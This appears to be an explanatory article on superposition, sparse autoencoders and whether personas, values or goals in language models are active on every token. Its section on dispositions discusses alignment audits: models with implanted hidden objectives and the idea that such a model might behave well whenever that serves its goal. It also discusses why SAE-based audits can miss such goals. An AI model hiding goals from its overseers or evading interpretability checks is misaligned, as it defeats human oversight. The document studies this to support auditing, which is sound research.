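# Always-active features in language models: superposition, sparse autoencoders and persistent goals or dispositions

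## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition occurs when a neural network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents, such as the language of a text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that researchers train on a model's internal activity to separate its features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the theory of superposition its present form, and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features of a small language model. Both lines of work assume that most features are off at any given moment, which is plausible for Arabic script or legal jargon but much less obvious for a goal, a value or a character trait, which might be on for a whole conversation.

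### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that treat every token position in the same way. At each position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is a list of thousands of numbers. This vector starts as a code for the token at that position. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the model makes its prediction from the final vector. The numbers a model computes along the way are called its activations.

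Attention lets each position take in information from earlier ones. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) traces single directions in the residual stream through this mechanism. What a layer writes at one position can change which earlier positions that position attends to and how strongly later positions attend to it. A transformer has no running state that persists from token to token, so for something to be present in the residual stream throughout a conversation, the model has to compute it afresh at each position or fetch it from an earlier one.

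### Features as directions

An individual neuron, one entry in a layer's list of activations, usually has no single clear meaning. In the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Elhage and colleagues instead described features as directions. Each feature has a fixed direction W_i and a value x_i that measures how strongly the feature is present, and the activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + … over all the features. French text would add some amount of a "French" direction, regardless of which other features were present. They found "feature" hard to define and tried three working definitions without committing firmly to any. A serviceable definition is that a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents, usually as a direction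 in its activations. Some features seem to need more than one direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a long review of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes representations of days of the week and months that appear to lie on a circle, which takes two dimensions.

A space of 2,000 dimensions has room for only 2,000 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes interference, because a reading of one feature picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with its own.

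The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Three arrows of length 1 start from a single point, 120 degrees apart, and represent French, computer code and legal language. When only French is present, the activation vector lies along the French arrow, so its reading is 1 on that arrow and −½ on each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero (the ReLU function, a standard part of neural networks) then gives the correct value for all three features. When French and code are both fully on, each reads ½ instead of 1. When all three are equally on, the arrows cancel and the vector is zero, just as it is when nothing is on, and Shi and colleagues point out that no method of reading can tell those two cases apart. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions, provided that they rarely occur together.

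Networks can learn arrangements of this kind in training, without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature was always on, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was off most of the time, the network stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles.

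The evidence is less direct for large models. Shi and colleagues found no study that had counted more recoverable features than dimensions inside a trained network. They list as an open question whether superposition is a true description of trained models or only a useful one.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers know the features in a toy network because they put them there, but in a real model they have to infer both the feature directions and their values from recorded activation vectors. This is impossible in general, since there are more unknowns than measurements. Bricken and colleagues stress that only sparsity makes it possible, because if all but a few of the unknowns are zero, far fewer combinations can account for a given vector.

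A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an approximate way of doing this. It rebuilds an activation vector x from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder, on the upper line, turns x into a much longer vector f, in which most entries are zero and none are negative; σ is a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The decoder, on the lower line, produces the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_dec is a direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts that f specifies. One entry of the dictionary, with its activation and its direction, is a latent. The decoder bias b_dec is a fixed vector that goes into every reconstruction whatever the token, which makes it a possible home for anything constant. Training looks for the weights that minimise

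‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

where the squared error rewards a faithful copy, S(f) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and λ sets the balance between them.

SAEs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity:

- **L1** sets S(f) to the sum of the entries of f, which makes latents compete: each has to justify its size by what it contributes to the reconstruction, as Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, describe it.
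- **TopK** does without the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token, setting the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalises the number of active latents.

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They kept the encoder simple partly because a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Dictionaries have since grown much larger; one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million latents.

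The evidence is against treating the latents as the model's features, although many papers use the two words interchangeably. Shi and colleagues reviewed the questions that the field had set out to answer and concluded that dictionary learning does not return the model's own directions. In one test on a chess-playing network, SAEs scored 0.48 for coverage of known facts about the board, while probes, simple classifiers trained to detect one named property, scored 0.98 on the same activations. In another test, SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points did about as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence of a missing feature, and a latent with a convincing label may not correspond to anything that the model uses.

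### Activation density

The activation density of a feature or latent is the share of tokens on which it is active. Bricken and colleagues closely examined a latent for Arabic script that is rarely active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Its density would be about 0.16% if it were active on every Arabic token, but it is not active on all of them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a frequently active latent in a late layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. This latent raises or lowers the probability of tokens that begin with the letter R, and it is active on 16% of tokens, at least a hundred times as often as the Arabic one.

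Most latents are rarely active. In *Features that Make a Difference* (2024), which compares several types of SAE at the same overall sparsity, the median latent was active on between 0.24% and 1.10% of tokens, depending on the type. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense when its density is above 10%. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing text that activates a chosen latent, uses a much lower cutoff. It excludes latents with a density above 2% as "extremely common", to avoid those that are always on and hard to interpret. This is sensible for the benchmark's purpose, but if a lasting goal had a latent, the filter would exclude it.

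Papers also do not always define density the same way. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of how a model represents the character it is playing, defines density as the share of samples in which a latent is active. It checks only certain positions, such as the boundary between two turns and the words "you" and "I". For the pronouns, one active occurrence is enough for a sample to count. A latent could therefore have a density of 100% and still be inactive on most tokens.

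### Dispositions, personas and hidden goals

A disposition is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, such as a goal, a value or a character trait. A persona is a coherent set of dispositions that reads as one character. The most familiar persona is the Assistant, the helpful character that answers chatbot users. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that developers then refine one of them into the Assistant, whose traits and goals largely determine how the finished model behaves. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the model should represent something about who is speaking for as long as the Assistant speaks.

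However, a model can have a lasting tendency without a lasting activation. For example, a tendency to flatter people about their writing could be stored in the model's weights but not appear in the residual stream until someone pastes in a poem. Finding out whether dispositions are always active requires measurement, since the definition doesn't imply that they are or aren't.

Much of the interest in the question comes from people who check models for goals that nobody meant them to have. Good behaviour is weak evidence that a model has no such goal, since a model with a hidden goal might behave well whenever that served the goal. For this reason, Anthropic argues for alignment audits, which look for the objectives behind a model's behaviour. To test the idea, its researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four teams investigate it, with SAEs among their tools. *AuditBench*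 (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for testing such methods, each with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as opposition to AI regulation.

SAEs appeal to auditors because they can be used without deciding in advance what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of the property, which an auditor searching for a hidden goal is unlikely to have. An SAE's dictionary provides candidate features without such labels. The dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, includes latents that its makers described as responding to deception and to power-seeking. If dictionaries capture lasting goals, an auditor has some chance of finding one by examining the active latents, but if they tend to omit such goals, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model has none.

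### The puzzle

Superposition is useful when features are usually inactive, and SAE training favours descriptions in which latents are usually inactive. A lasting goal, however, may always be active.

Existing theory does not resolve this. Shi and colleagues treat dense structure as a challenge to the sparsity assumption itself, and they note that the standard guarantees for recovering sparse features do not directly cover a representation with an additional dense part. The early successes do not help much either. The four latents that Bricken and colleagues studied in most detail, which they say they chose for ease of analysis, respond to Arabic, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 code, so each is active only on some text. Researchers usually work out what a latent stands for by comparing text where it is active with text where it is not, which they cannot do for a latent that is always active.

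Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is how a model stores something that is present on nearly every token. The model might give it a dedicated direction, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, predicts that frequent features get cleaner directions than rare ones. It might also have to share directions with other features, or the model might keep it out of the activations altogether. The second question is whether an SAE will show it, if it is in the residual stream, as a latent that a person could find and recognise.

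A goal could have a clean direction of its own that is easy to find if you know where to look, yet never appear in a list of active latents because the SAE has absorbed it into the decoder bias. Conversely, a latent that is on for most of a text may have nothing to do with goals. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues catalogued track how far the current token is from the start of its sentence.

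## Why superposition needs features that are usually off

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues is simple enough to show exactly how much error results when features share a dimension, and how that error depends on how often the features are active. Sharing adds little error when the features are rarely active, but much more when they are often active. A network can still store a frequently active feature by giving it its own dimension, but the number of dimensions is limited.

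### The toy model

The input is a list of n feature values. Each value x_i is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, so p is the activation density. The network compresses the n values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstructs them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction W_i. To read feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with W_i, adds a bias b_i and sets a negative result to zero. Training minimises the average of

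Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where the importance I_i stands for how much a larger network would suffer from getting feature i wrong.

Storing another feature removes the error of ignoring it but adds interference wherever its direction overlaps with others. Elhage and colleagues explain that without the ReLU, the interference always outweighs the gain once all m dimensions are in use. The best such network keeps only the m principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. When a single feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference on the others, and a slightly negative bias lets it remove small positive interference too. Both reductions in interference depend on inputs with few active features, which are common only if p is small.

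With five features in two dimensions and a density of 20%, the network stored the four most important features and left out the fifth. The four formed two antipodal pairs, meaning that the two features in each pair pointed in opposite directions. At a density of 10%, the network stored all five features as a pentagon. In a larger version with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the network used antipodal pairs over a wide range of densities.

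There is some evidence that superposition also depends on sparsity outside this model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates that small networks trained on algorithmic tasks represent no more than about one feature per neuron, and suggests that the inputs to these tasks are not sparse enough for superposition.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The antipodal solution sets W = [1, −1] with zero biases, so h = x_1 − x_2. If only one feature is active, the model reconstructs both values exactly. If both are active, it reconstructs the larger value as the difference between the two and the smaller value as zero. Each reconstruction is too low by the smaller value, so the total squared error is 2·min(x_1, x_2)².

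For two independent uniform values, the smaller one has density 2(1 − t), and the average of its square is ∫ 2t²(1 − t) dt = 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so the expected cost of sharing is

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

Alternatively, the network can keep x_1 exactly and always output the mean of x_2, which is p/2, by means of a bias. The cost is then the variance of x_2, its average square minus the square of its mean:

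p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing is cheaper when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4. This simplifies to 7p/12 < 1/3, or p < 4/7, which is about 0.57.

| Density p | Cost of sharing | Cost of dropping one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

Sharing a dimension causes loss only when both features are active at once, so the loss grows with p², where p is the probability that a feature is active. The loss from dropping a feature grows roughly with p when p is small. When p is 1%, dropping a feature causes about a hundred times as much loss as sharing. If both features are always active, sharing causes four times as much loss as dropping one.

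The 4/7 threshold depends on the details of the setup. Shi and colleagues work the same example for features that are either 0 or 1 and find a threshold of 1/2, with the network outputting zero for the dropped feature. If it outputs the mean instead, the threshold falls to 1/3. In the uniform case, making the two antipodal arrows slightly longer than 1 improves the shared solution and raises the threshold to about 0.58. Elhage and colleagues also published a comment by Tom McGrath of DeepMind, who solved the version without biases exactly and found a third solution at high density, in which both features point the same way with a length of about 1/√2 and the network outputs their average for each. With equal arrows, this solution has a loss of p/3 − p²/4, the same as dropping one feature and outputting its mean, so the threshold stays at 4/7.

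Unequal importance makes sharing less attractive. Suppose that the first feature has importance 1 and the second a smaller importance I. Sharing now costs (1 + I)p²/6, because the second feature also spoils the reading of the first, while dropping the second costs only I(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing wins when

p < 4I / (2 + 5I).

The density threshold for sharing a dimension is 0.44 if the second feature is half as important as the first, and 0.16 if it is a tenth as important. A network may therefore drop a minor feature that is active on a fifth of inputs, even though it would let two equally important features of that density share a dimension. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each combination of density and relative importance, and found similarly sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, making it share a dimension and giving it its own.

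The same calculation works for unequal densities, the case that matters most for a lasting disposition. Suppose one feature is always active, with a value that still varies between 0 and 1, and the other has density q. If they share a line, the loss is q/3, because they coincide whenever the second is active. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of only q/3 − q²/4, so sharing a line in this way is worse than dropping it, however rare it is.

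### Interference among many features

A language model has thousands of dimensions, and each feature overlaps slightly with a great many others. If every direction has length 1, reading feature j gives

W_j·h = x_j + Σ x_i (W_i·W_j),

where the sum runs over all the other features. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average overlap of zero and an average squared overlap of 1/d. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) derives from this that, when k features of size 1 are active, the noise in reading one of them is about √((k − 1)/d).

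That figure describes a single input. Over many inputs, a bias can subtract the average of the interference, so only its variation matters. For independent features, the variance of the noise is Σ Var(x_i)(W_i·W_j)², which is roughly

Σ Var(x_i) / d.

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, carefully arranged directions can hardly do better than random ones. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the total squared overlap of any set of directions of equal length. For 100,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, this bound is only about 4% below the total for random directions.

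A feature that is either 0 or 1 has a variance of p(1 − p). With d = 4,096, the formula gives:

| Number of features | Density | Active on average | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.035 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.78 |

In the first case, a network can read the features fairly well. If the noise is roughly normal and the network counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.7, it will miss about three of the 100 active features and wrongly count, on average, fewer than one of the other 99,900 as active. The 20 dense features in the second row produce even less noise. In the third case, the network misclassifies about a quarter of the features even with the best threshold, 0.5.

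These are averages, and guarantees for every possible input are much harder to meet. In the worst case, all the overlaps push a reading in the same direction, and the error grows with k rather than √k. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that for one fixed linear readout to work on every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow nearly with k². *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) attributes this growth to requiring accuracy on all combinations at once, and derives guarantees that hold with high probability instead. Both kinds of guarantee depend on the number of features active together, and an always-on feature adds one to that number on every token.

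### What a threshold can filter

A threshold protects a feature from noise mainly while the feature is off, when its true value is zero and the threshold sets any small reading to zero. Once the feature is on, the noise is added to the reading. A feature with a density of 0.001 is exposed to this noise on one token in a thousand, whereas an always-active feature is exposed on every token. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* separates the false positives that interference can cause when a feature is inactive from the false negatives it can cause when a feature is active.

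This limit applies to features that come in degrees. If a feature is strictly on or off, a network can round each reading to 0 or 1, which removes the noise in both states. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) proves that with d² features in d dimensions, rounding at ½ almost always recovers exactly which features are active, provided no more than about d/log d are active at once. Any linear readout of the same features has a typical error of at least order √(s/d), where s is the number of active features. A model could therefore read a dense on/off feature, such as whether it is playing a character at all, despite some interference, but it would have more trouble reading how hostile the character currently is.

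### Constant features and dense features that vary

A feature with the same value on every token adds nothing to the noise. It shifts every activation vector by the same amount, so it adds a constant offset to every reading, which a bias can cancel. The toy model would not need to store such a feature, because a bias can output its value without error. Likewise, a language model's weights and biases could encode a goal that never varied.

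The always-active features in Elhage and colleagues' experiments still vary between 0 and 1 from one input to the next. Each has a variance of 1/12, the same as an on/off feature that is on for about 9% of tokens. The variance of an on/off feature is greatest when it is on for 50% of tokens, and falls after that. A feature that is on for 99% of tokens adds as little noise as one that is on for 1%, because it too has the same value on nearly every token.

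Whether a feature counts as constant depends on the data. If a model plays a cheerful character in half of its conversations and a gloomy one in the other half, "cheerful" is constant within each conversation. Over all conversations, its density is 50%, which gives it the highest variance an on/off feature can have. The biases of a trained network are the same in every conversation, so they cannot cancel a shift that is present in only half of them. A disposition can therefore be steady from token to token and still be hard to store in superposition.

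### A budget for dense features

A feature that is both dense and variable is best stored in its own dimension, where it and the other features don't interfere with each other. This leaves one fewer dimension for everything else. Suppose a model with 4,096 dimensions holds the 100,000 sparse features from the table and has to add 30 on/off features with a density of 50%.

If the 30 features share space with the rest, the noise in every reading rises by 3.7%. If they get 30 dimensions to themselves, the sparse features have 4,066 dimensions left and their noise rises by only 0.4%, while the dense features become free of noise. The formula implies that, roughly, a dedicated dimension is worthwhile when a feature's variance exceeds the variance of the noise. Here the noise variance is about 0.024, so a dedicated dimension is worthwhile for on/off features with a density between about 2.5% and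 97.5%.

If 3,000 dense features each had their own dimension, the sparse features would have 1,096 dimensions left, and the noise in reading them would nearly double, to 0.30. Ten thousand dense features would not fit. Elhage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Up to a constant factor, n features that are each active on a small fraction p of inputs need at least n·p·log(1/p) dimensions. By this bound, a feature that is active on 10% of inputs needs about 33 times as many dimensions as one that is active on 0.1%.

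A model therefore has room for some dense features. If its lasting dispositions can be described by a few dozen varying quantities, storing them without interference would take less than 1% of its dimensions. If it needed a separate dense feature for each of several thousand traits, it would have to drop some, merge some or store them with a lot of interference.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, make the idea of a budget exact. They define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

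C_i = (W_i·W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i·W_j)²

A feature's capacity is 1 if it is at right angles to all the others and ½ if it belongs to an antipodal pair. The capacities of all features cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. Scherlis and colleagues worked out the best way to divide capacity in a network that computes a weighted sum of squared feature values. Features with importance above some value λ each get a full dimension, those below 2λ/(k − 1) get none, and those in between share dimensions. Here k is the kurtosis of the features, a measure of how much of their variation comes from rare, large values.

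Sharing dimensions helps only if the features' kurtosis, k, is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. For features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniformly distributed around zero, k is 9/(5p), so sharing helps only if p is below 0.6. When p is 1%, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be about 90 times as important as the least important one that does. When p is 50%, it can be only 1.3 times as important, so nearly every feature gets either a full dimension or none.

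The threshold of 0.6 is close to 4/7, although the two networks perform different tasks. The boundary between sharing a dimension and having a dedicated one is less stable. When Scherlis and colleagues trained Elhage and colleagues' network on six features in three dimensions, a feature could share space with the others even when it was orders of magnitude more important.

### Experiments with unequal densities

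In these calculations, all features have the same density except the always-active one and the 30 dense ones. Real features vary in density, and experiments on small networks have produced seemingly opposite results. In some, a denser feature gets more room, while in others the network drops the densest features altogether.

Elhage and colleagues started from five equally important features, each with a density of 5%, stored as a pentagon in two dimensions, and varied the density of one. When that feature became more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When it became about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network stopped storing it and stored the remaining four as two antipodal pairs.

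Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained networks on up to 10,240 features with widely differing frequencies. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights. With strong weight decay, the networks used their available dimensions for the most frequent features and did not represent the rest. With weak or negative weight decay, they represented nearly all the features, and the more frequent ones tended to have longer vectors. The most strongly represented features also overlapped less with one another. In both cases, then, more frequent features tended to get directions with less interference. However, by default only one feature was active per input on average, so these networks never had to represent many dense features at once.

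Jain (2024), in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models*, found that dense features, meaning those that are often active, can either get dedicated dimensions or be dropped. The experiments used five features in two dimensions. When the most important features were also the densest, the network gave them dedicated dimensions and made the less important ones share. When the most important features were the rarest, all the features that the network kept were in superposition. When all five were equally important and differed only in density, the network dropped the densest ones.

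Jain had not expected this last result and could not explain it, but two readers suggested reasons. One argued that a dense feature takes up room that several sparse features could use. The other suggested that the network represents a nearly constant feature through its bias. The error from replacing a feature by its mean supports both suggestions. For a feature with density p and uniform values, the mean squared error is p/3 − p²/4, which rises to 0.111 at p = 2/3 and then falls to 0.083 at p = 1. Above a density of two thirds, replacing a more frequent feature by its mean causes less error, while the feature interferes with its neighbours more often. The two results are compatible because the density in the pentagon experiment started at 5%, where dropping a more frequent feature still causes more error.

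In 4,000 training runs with six on/off features in two dimensions, Neubauer and Assis raised the density of all the features together. At densities up to about 4%, the best solution was a hexagon that included all six. It changed to a pentagon at 6% and to various four-sided arrangements at 19%. At 57%, the highest density for which they describe the solutions in detail, two very different solutions did about equally well. In one, all the biases had become positive, so the network's default output had features partly on, and it used the two dimensions to correct this. In the other, one feature had a dimension to itself and the remaining five shared the other dimension. This second solution seemed to depend on chance, since networks got stuck in it when one bias happened to start out large.

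In these experiments, how a network stores a feature depends on how much errors in that feature increase the loss, as well as on the feature's density. A dense feature gets its own dimension if those errors increase the loss a lot. Otherwise, the network may use only the bias to approximate it. If this carries over to language models, a disposition that strongly affects the next token on most of a text would probably get its own direction, while one that is always present but seldom affects the output probably would not.

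### Features that occur together

The calculations also assume that features are independent, but the features of a persona probably are not. For example, formality, patience and caution may well all rise when a model plays a doctor. If feature directions are random, correlation alone does not change the average noise, because the overlaps between directions are still as likely to be positive as negative. But a network can learn directions that suit the correlations.

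*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) measures the actual interference between two features as the average of their overlap multiplied by both of their values. By this measure, features whose directions overlap strongly don't interfere if they are never active together. Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement in their networks, which represented features that never coincide as opposite directions. An always-active feature can't be paired this way because it is active whenever any other feature is. Two independent features that are each active on one input in a thousand coincide on one input in a million, but each coincides with an always-active feature on one input in a thousand.

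Features that were active together were harder to store. Elhage and colleagues' networks put them at right angles when there was room, and otherwise side by side. When there was too little room for either, the networks merged them, storing only their sum and losing the difference between them. One test used three pairs of features in two dimensions, with the two features in each pair always active together. Up to a density of about 5%, the network kept all six features separate. It merged one pair between 5% and 15%, and all three above 25%. If language models behave similarly, they might store several dense traits that usually occur together as a single direction for a whole persona. This would use far less capacity but make the separate traits harder to recover.

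Recent work has found that correlation between features can also help the network reconstruct them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a version of the toy model on real text. Each feature recorded whether one of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia, so the features had natural frequencies and correlations. Words that often appear together received overlapping directions, and the overlap improved their reconstruction. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so the interference from one was evidence for the other. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed the word better in its usual context than alone. A ReLU with a negative bias still prevented the network from marking "Christmas" as present whenever the passage was merely about winter.

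Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, because a readout without a threshold can recover the features. It appears when the data vary mainly along a small number of directions, and tight compression and weight decay both encourage it. In one network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words were linearly readable by their criterion, while 4,073 rarer ones needed a nonlinear readout. Frequent features can therefore be read without a threshold, which would do little for a dense feature anyway. Assuming that features are independent overstates how hard it is to store dense features if those features largely vary together. But the network was an autoencoder for lists of words, and Prieto and colleagues do not fully explain when each mechanism dominates.

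A goal might also be active all the time but matter only occasionally. *Conditional Importance in Toy Models of Superposition* tested whether a network can store more features of this kind by letting two of them share a direction if they never matter at the same time. The network had 10 dimensions for 20 features, ten of which mattered on some inputs and the other ten on the rest. It stored 16 to 18 of them, about as many as when their importance was fixed, because a feature that does not matter still interferes with others while it is active. When the experimenter instead set features to zero whenever they did not matter, the network stored all 20. By the same reasoning, a language model could store more features if it computed "this goal is relevant here", which is usually off, instead of keeping the goal itself active on every token.

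## Are personas, values and goals active on every token?

Current evidence suggests that a persona is active through most of what a model writes, but not in the same form through what it reads. Emotions and preferences seem to be active mainly where they are relevant to the text. Whether a disposition counts as dense also depends on how common it is in the data.

### Four ways to store a disposition

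If a model reliably declines to help with fraud, the network could produce this behaviour in at least four ways, each with different consequences for the residual stream.

A persona, value or goal could add the same vector on every token of every text. This constant offset would have a density of 100% and no variance, so a bias could cancel its effect on other features. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper on which parts of a language model might count as minds, points out that a common fine-tuning technique can learn to add a fixed vector like this to every activation.

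The activation along a direction could also stay steady within a conversation but differ between conversations. For a wariness direction, it might stay near 0.8 in a conversation with a suspicious user and near 0.1 in a chat about gardening. The wariness feature would then be active on every token of the first conversation, and its overall density would depend on how common such conversations are.

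It would be more efficient for the model to detect the fraud once, at the end of the request, and store the result at that position, where later positions could retrieve it through attention when it is relevant. The model would then behave consistently throughout the conversation, even though the relevant feature would be active on only some of the tokens.

Finally, the tendency could exist only in the weights. The "fraud" and "refusal" features would each be active when relevant, but no activation would represent the tendency itself.

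| Storage | Density within a relevant conversation | Density over all data |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | 100% | 100%, with no variance |
| Value held through a context | Near 100% | About the share of tokens in such contexts |
| State fetched by attention | Anywhere from a few tokens to most | Lower than that share |
| Weights alone | None for the disposition itself | None for the disposition itself |

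A real disposition may combine several of these. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) think it likely that the weights encode some aspects of the Assistant that never appear explicitly in the activations. Some evidence suggests that weights can select a persona. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes a method by Ye and colleagues that removes up to 60% of the connections in each layer, keeping those that matter most on one persona's text. The remaining network takes on that persona without a vector being added to its activations. However, removing connections also changes the activations, so the persona may still have an activation of its own.

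### Density within a conversation and over all data

The two densities in the table are related by a simple product:

overall density = (share of tokens in contexts with the disposition) × (share of those tokens on which it is active)

A persona that is present on every token of 1% of conversations is active on about 1% of all tokens, if conversations are of similar length. That is rare enough for superposition, even though the persona stays active throughout those conversations. This reasoning does not apply to the default Assistant. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the model writes 60% of the tokens in a conversation.

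| Case | Tokens in such contexts | Active within them | Overall density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare persona, active on every token | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Rare persona, active only in replies | 1% | 60% | 0.6% |
| Default Assistant in chat data | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Default Assistant where 2% of the data are chats | 1.9% | 60% | 1.1% |

The Assistant persona is present far too often in chat data to meet the sparsity condition, so a feature for it would be a good candidate for a dedicated dimension. But the same feature would be about as rare as many ordinary features in a broad collection of documents.

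The Assistant's density is probably higher than the share of conversations in which the model answers normally. Danilov and colleagues compared SAE latents of Gemma 3 4B when it answered normally, when it played an assigned character such as a janitor or a dog, and when it wrote a story. In the three layers they examined, normal answers and role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 of the latents that passed their filters, while normal answers and stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. The model therefore seems to keep part of the Assistant active when it plays a character. The filters also removed latents that were about equally common in all the settings, so the study could not have found a disposition that was active everywhere.

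A rare persona that lasts for a whole conversation causes interference that its overall density does not capture. If its direction overlaps slightly with the one for legal language, every reading of legal language in that conversation is off by a similar amount in the same direction, so later layers cannot reduce the error by averaging over tokens. Averaged over all data, the error is still as small as for any other feature with a density of 1%.

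### Extracting and reading persona vectors

Much of the evidence on personas comes from persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. As Lambert describes the method, it starts from the name and a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy. A language model writes pairs of system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other suppresses it. The model under study then answers questions under both prompts, and the researchers average its residual stream over all the tokens of each response. The persona vector at layer ℓ is the difference between the two groups:

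v_ℓ = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

They choose the layer at which adding the vector changes behaviour most. To measure the trait, they project an activation onto the vector by taking their dot product. The projection at the last token of the prompt predicts how strongly the response will show the trait. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the vector at every token it generates.

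None of these steps shows whether the trait is continuously active. A reading of 1 on each of 100 tokens has the same average as a reading of 10 on ten of them and zero on the rest. The projection at the end of the prompt covers only one position. Steering at every token shows that a continuous signal is enough to change behaviour, but an intermittent signal might be enough when the model runs without steering.

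Projections also have no natural "off" value. Any activation has some projection onto any direction, and where zero falls depends on which average the researchers subtracted. The share of tokens on which a reserved-to-outgoing axis is active therefore means little until someone sets a threshold. The variance along the axis is more informative and matters more for storage.

The method works for values as well as styles of speech. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) extracted a vector for altruism from the responses of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, to 50 moral dilemmas. When the model then divided $100 between itself and another player, it gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. But a direction can control how a model talks about a value without controlling the corresponding choices. A similar vector for forgiveness made the model sound more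 forgiving but act less so in several games. For example, it sent only $30 to a partner who had betrayed it.

Sun and Zhang also found that the model's projection onto the altruism vector was about the same whether it was given no instructions or told to be selfish. They suggest that the model may be selfish by default, or that the vector may capture altruism but not its opposite. If the second explanation is right, altruism is largely inactive until a prompt calls for it. But they averaged their readings over whole responses too, so the results don't show which tokens it is active on.

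### A small space of personas

Lu and colleagues extended the method from single traits to 275 characters, including a teacher, a jester, a ghost and a hive. They studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each character. After discarding out-of-character responses, they averaged the activations for each character and looked for the main directions in which the averages differed.

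Beckmann and Butlin report that a small number of directions accounted for 70% of the variance among roles in each model: 4 in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The most important direction was much the same in all three models, with characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the evaluator and the consultant at the other. The default Assistant was very near one end of this direction, but somewhere in the middle of the others.

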